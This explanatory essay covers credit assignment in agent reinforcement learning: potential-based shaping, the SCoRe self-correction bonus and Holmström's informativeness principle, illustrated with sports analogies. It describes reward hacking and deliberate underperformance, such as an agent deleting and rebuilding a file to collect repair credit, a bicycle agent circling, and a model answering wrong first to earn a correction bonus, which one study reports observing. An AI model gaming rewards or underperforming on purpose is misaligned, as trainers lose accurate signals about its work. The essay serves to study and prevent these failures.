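For tool tasks of 5 to 20 turns, Zhang lists GiGPO, AgentPRM and Turn-PPO as promising. AgentPRM trains a critic to judge whole turns, and its developers report that it needs an eighth as much data as labelling steps with fresh rollouts. The evidence for GiGPO on these tasks is good, with large gains over GRPO across repeated runs, but it comes from two simulated benchmarks and small models. Later work still compares against GiGPO. For example, *State2State* (2026) tests whether its own training method still helps when GiGPO already supplies step-level credit.

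The evidence is thinner for long software tasks. One candidate, HCAPO, has a language model review a finished attempt and estimate how other actions would have turned out. Zhang cautions that knowing the outcome doesn't separate luck from contribution, so these estimates need checking against real reruns. Another candidate, CARL, updates the model only at the decisions where it was least certain. CARL matched full training with 72% fewer updates, but it can miss a decisive mistake that the agent made confidently.

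Most tests of these methods used tasks of 5 to 30 turns, far fewer than the 50 to 100 or more that software agents often take. No one has systematically compared using a fixed budget for finer credit with using it for more attempts. Zhang expects finer credit to be more valuable as tasks get longer. This fits the arithmetic above but remains a conjecture.

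## When the agent made the situation it inherits

Long tasks also give an agent time to create its own problems. The methods described so far take the starting state as given and measure what the agent did from there. They give too much credit to an agent that caused the bad situation it starts from, like a starting pitcher who loads the bases and then strikes out three batters.

Suppose a coding agent takes over a program that it has a 60% chance of finishing. It deletes a configuration file that the program needs, then notices the mistake and rebuilds the file:

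| Part of the episode | Value before | Value after | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the file | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Rebuilds the file | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Whole episode | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Value added, the reward plus the change in state value, is zero over the whole episode. That seems right, since the agent left the program as it found it. But a rater who sees only the second half will credit the agent with +0.4. She hasn't misjudged what she saw. Her clip could be identical to one of an agent rebuilding a file that someone else had deleted, and that agent would deserve the +0.4.

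Splitting an episode into pieces causes no error if every piece is evaluated and each starts at the value where the previous one ended. One session then loses 0.4 for handing over a damaged program, and the next gains 0.4 for repairing it. RE24 works this way, since the expected runs when one pitcher leaves are also the expected runs when his successor arrives. The error occurs when the session that repaired the program is evaluated but the one that damaged it is not.

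This error is easy to make with AI agents, because one session often picks up files and notes that an earlier session of the same model left. The sessions share one policy even though they look like two workers, so a habit of making messes and a habit of cleaning them up can develop together.

Whether the +0.4 does harm depends on how the trainer uses it. If the trainer credits only the repair, the agent learns to rebuild missing files, which is useful. But if the trainer treats the +0.4 as a reward, ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the actions that came before the repair. The deletion is then credited with a reward that the agent could not have received by leaving the file alone.

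### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Trainers have good reason to reward progress, because the real reward often comes too late to guide an agent. A bonus for each test that a program newly passes lets the agent learn before the whole program works. But it is hard to choose a bonus that the agent can't collect without doing anything useful.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. In their method, *potential-based shaping*, the trainer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to every state. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

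F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The sum *telescopes*, meaning the potentials in the middle cancel, as the intermediate values did in the sum of Ames's three outs. If the trainer sets the potential to zero wherever the task ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change that amount, so the policy that was best under the true reward is still best.

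An inaccurate potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. The potential does need to be zero at the end, because otherwise an agent could gain by ending the task early in a promising state.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the trainer can assume something more about the task.

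If the potential is the state value V, the true reward plus the extra reward equals the value added, r + γV(s′) − V(s). A trainer can therefore reward value added over a whole task without changing the best policy, as long as V stays fixed and losses count as much as gains.

Even the γ in the formula is needed, because without it an agent can gain reward by moving back and forth. Suppose γ is 0.99, the trainer leaves it out of F, and an agent moves between states with potentials of 0.2 and 0.6. Going up adds 0.4 to its reward. Coming down one step later subtracts 0.4, which discounting reduces to 0.396, so the agent gains 0.004 on each round trip.

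### The bicycle that went in circles

The agent profits much more if the trainer rewards gains and doesn't penalise losses, which is why the bicycle agent mentioned earlier rode in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had the agent learn to balance on the bicycle and ride it to a particular place at the same time. To help it, they borrowed shaping from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards partial progress towards the behaviour she wants. They rewarded the agent for the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and didn't penalise it for the rest.

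To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the goal is 500 metres away, each metre of approach earns 0.01, and arriving earns 10 and ends the task. Riding straight there earns 15. Riding in a circle 60 metres across brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and then takes it back again, so each lap earns 0.6. Without discounting, the agent matches the direct route's reward after 25 laps and can exceed it by continuing to circle.

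If the agent lost 0.01 for each metre of retreat, the extra reward would be a difference of potentials, with Φ equal to −0.01 times the distance to the goal. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that don't come from a potential. They also describe how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals. With a potential based on subgoals, an agent that undoes a subgoal loses the extra reward it gained by finishing it.

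A rater can recreate the bicycle's reward without writing a formula. If she praises every repair but never penalizes the damage, and the trainer adds up her ratings as rewards, the coding agent can earn 0.4 each time it deletes and rebuilds the file.

### Paying a model to correct itself

The same problem arises when a trainer wants a language model to correct its own mistakes. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe. The model answers a problem, receives an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and answers again without feedback on whether the first answer was right.

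Models that haven't been trained to do this do it badly. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. It changed 4.6% of the answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

The first answer is part of the situation that the second attempt inherits, and the model made it. SCoRe rewards improvement on it with a bonus of

α(r₂ − r₁)

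where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, at the first and second attempts. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, later trained other models with SCoRe and set α to 10. The rewards are then:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward at first attempt | Reward at second attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
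| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the training program credits the first attempt with the total reward across attempts, a model that knows the answer does best by getting it wrong first and then "correcting" it. Crediting the first attempt with only its own reward removes this incentive.

Kumar and colleagues add the bonus to the second attempt's reward. The first answer is already fixed when the second attempt begins, so r₁ acts as a baseline. By the proof in the previous section, subtracting it doesn't change the second attempt's average update. With α at 10, the bonus just makes a right second answer count 11 times as much. The subtraction can affect the average update only through the first attempt, where it rewards a wrong answer.

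The main protection for the first answer is a separate stage of training. In Stage I, the model earns reward only for its second answer, and a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the untrained model. In Stage II, the model earns reward for both answers and the bonus for the second, and a weaker penalty applies to both.

Kumar and colleagues designed these stages to prevent a different failure. When they trained a model on its second answers without these safeguards, it learned to give its best answer first and then hardly change it. The penalty kept the first answers much as they were, so they still contained mistakes for the second attempt to correct. It also discourages the model from weakening its first answers on purpose.

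The results show no sign of deliberate weakening. After training, the model got 60.0% of the problems right at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. Trained without the bonus, it got 60.0% and 62.6%. The bonus seems to have helped a little, though the difference is only nine problems out of 500. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, first-attempt accuracy fell by two problems, from 53.7% to 52.4%, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

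Abbasloo and Cheng's experiments allow a further check on two models from other families. Average accuracy at the first attempt, over nine benchmarks, was:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 27.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.1% | 37.0% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 32.9% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 36.9% |

SCoRe raised first-attempt accuracy in both models. In Gemma, the gain was smaller than from training for accuracy alone, and the results varied much more between training runs. The bonus might explain the smaller gain, but so might Stage I, which took up half the training and held the first answers in place.

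The last row of the table is Abbasloo and Cheng's own method. The model answers, argues against its answer, judges whether the opposing argument reached the right answer, and then answers again. They warn that rewarding corrections encourages a model to make its first answer worse, and they report seeing this happen in their own code.

Under this reward, a model gains nothing by faking a mistake. A right first answer earns 1, a right ruling 0.4 and a right final answer 1. A right final answer earns 2 instead if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong, because the model then had to find the right answer by itself. A model that is right throughout earns 2.4. One that fakes a mistake and then corrects it earns 2.4 if the opposing answer is wrong and 1.4 if the opposing answer is right.

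A potential would remove SCoRe's incentive too. The bonus is already a difference of potentials if the potential is α when the latest answer is right and 0 otherwise, but the model receives it only at the second attempt. If the first attempt also earned its own difference, αr₁, being right twice would earn 12 in total and being wrong and then right would earn 11. The drawback is that Kumar and colleagues wanted the bonus to make correcting a mistake earn more than avoiding it, and it would no longer do so.

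Rewarding only the final answer avoids these bonuses but ignores how the model got there. Abbasloo and Cheng point out that the reward is the same whether a model keeps a right answer or discards it and finds it again. They report that training for accuracy alone made models discard and recover right answers increasingly often. The coding agent took a similar detour when it deleted and repaired its file. Such detours don't lower the final score, but in real work they can do damage before they end. If the missing file takes a website down for an hour, the evaluator should subtract that loss from the reward.

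### Long shots that players stopped avoiding

An agent may also avoid a useful action because it expects to be blamed for the result. A basketball player who gets the ball far from the basket with two seconds left in a quarter can only try a very long shot, called a heave. A missed heave hardly hurts the team, but it used to lower the player's shooting percentage, and some contracts pay bonuses based on that percentage. Many players therefore waited until just after the buzzer to shoot, so that a miss wouldn't count.

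According to CHGO, a Chicago sports site, NBA players have taken 6,413 shots from beyond half court since the 2013–14 season and made 239 of them, or 3.7%. Each basket scores three points, so an attempt yields about 0.11 points on average, compared with zero for holding the ball.

In the 2025–26 season, the NBA began to record a missed heave as the team's attempt instead of the player's. CBS Sports' *NBA to count missed end-of-quarter heaves as team field goals* (2025) lists three conditions:

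- The player shoots in the final three seconds of one of the first three quarters.
- He shoots from beyond the outer edge of the centre circle, extended across the court, which is about 36 feet from the basket.
- The play began in his team's own half of the court.

According to league data that CHGO obtained, players took 294 of these shots through November, compared with 151 over the same part of the previous season. They made seven, up from three, which added 12 points across the league. The comparison covers only about six weeks of each season and can't rule out other causes, but attempts also rose by 44% when the NBA's development league tried the rule a year earlier.

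The basketball writer Zach Lowe objected that the change lets off players who wouldn't risk a miss for their team. He liked how the old rule exposed them and honoured players such as Stephen Curry and Nikola Jokić, who took the shots anyway. Richard Jefferson, who played in the league for 17 years, called the change "cowardly" and objected that a successful heave still raises the player's own percentage (CBS Sports, *Richard Jefferson denounces cowardly NBA rule change*, 2025).

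Jefferson describes the same imbalance as in the bicycle's reward, where gains counted and losses didn't. It does much less harm in basketball because players can't create these situations at will, whereas the bicycle could ride any number of laps. Each game has only three quarter-endings that qualify. Jokić tried more heaves than anyone in 2024–25, and CBS Sports counts only 25, including any that don't meet the condition about where the play began.

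Measuring regret would answer Lowe's objection. If shooting is worth 0.11 points and holding the ball is worth 0, a player who holds it has a regret of 0.11 points. A player who shoots has no regret, whether or not the ball goes in. The new rule removed the old penalty for shooting and missing, but it doesn't penalise players who hold the ball.

A baseline like soccer's expected goals would address Jefferson's concern. At a 3.7% success rate, a player would gain about 0.96 for making a heave and lose about 0.04 for missing one, so an average shooter would lose nothing on average by trying.

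Success rates can affect AI agents in the same way. If an agent can choose its tasks and its trainer judges it by the share it completes, it scores best by avoiding the hard ones. Similarly, the agent in the previous section learned to avoid a search tool because of faults the agent hadn't caused.

### What counts as outside an agent's control

Most results depend on both conduct and chance, so it isn't enough to say that nobody should be blamed for what he couldn't control. Holmström's informativeness principle, mentioned earlier in connection with shots that hit the post, is a more exact test. In his 1979 work on how to pay someone whose effort the employer can't see, a result should count, even if chance also affected it, as long as it adds to what the employer's other records show about the person's conduct. It can do so only if some kinds of conduct make it more likely than others do.

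The principle even gives weight to results the person couldn't influence. For example, a neighbour's harvest helps a landowner judge whether a tenant farmer worked hard, because it shows how good the weather was. In training, the average result of a group of attempts helps in the same way, because it shows how hard the prompt was.

A missed heave is almost no evidence about shooting skill. Curry has made seven of his 123 shots from beyond half court, or 5.7%. Even if that were his true rate, he would miss 94% of the time, compared with 96% for players in general, so leaving the miss out of his percentage loses very little information. Lowe wanted to keep a record of whether a player took the shot, which is much better evidence about his willingness to risk his percentage for the team.

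The principle also applies to an agent that could have checked an inherited file before relying on it. Suppose an agent writes a report using a data file from someone else, and one such file in ten is corrupt. A check finds the corruption nine times out of ten, and the agent can then get a clean copy. Even with a clean file, 5% of reports are wrong for other reasons. With these invented figures:

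| | Agent checks | Agent doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a corrupt file | 1% | 10% |
| Report is wrong | 6% | 14.5% |
| Report is right | 94% | 85.5% |

The agent didn't corrupt the file, but a wrong report is still evidence that it didn't check. If half of all agents check, a wrong report raises the probability that this agent didn't from 50% to 71%, while a correct report lowers it only to 48%. By Holmström's principle, a wrong report should therefore count against the agent if the evaluator has no other evidence, and a correct report should earn it little credit for care.

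The answer depends on what the evaluator knows. If a log shows whether the agent checked, the wrong report gives no further evidence of that. The evaluator can penalize a missing check every time, including in the 85.5% of cases where the report turned out right. If no check could have revealed that the file was corrupt, a careful agent would have failed too, so the failure is not evidence of whether this agent was careful. And if the delay from checking did more harm than the errors that checking prevented, a good agent would have skipped it.

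A rater can judge the coding agent's missing configuration file in the same way. If the agent had no access to the program before the file disappeared, the damage is not evidence about its conduct. If it did have access, then under the principle, the rater should use a record such as a version history that shows who deleted the file. Without such a record, the rater can't tell whether the agent repaired damage it inherited or damage it caused.

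Choosing a baseline involves a judgement about what the agent could control, even if the evaluator never states it. Suppose the evaluator learns afterwards that the data file was corrupt and treats the corrupt file as part of the starting state. If his reference player never checks files, the state is worth 0, and an agent that failed loses nothing. If his reference player always checks, it finds the corruption 90% of the time and then writes a correct report 95% of the time, so the state is worth 0.855 and an agent that failed loses 0.855. An evaluator who calls the failure "outside the agent's control" is therefore assuming that the reference player would have failed too.
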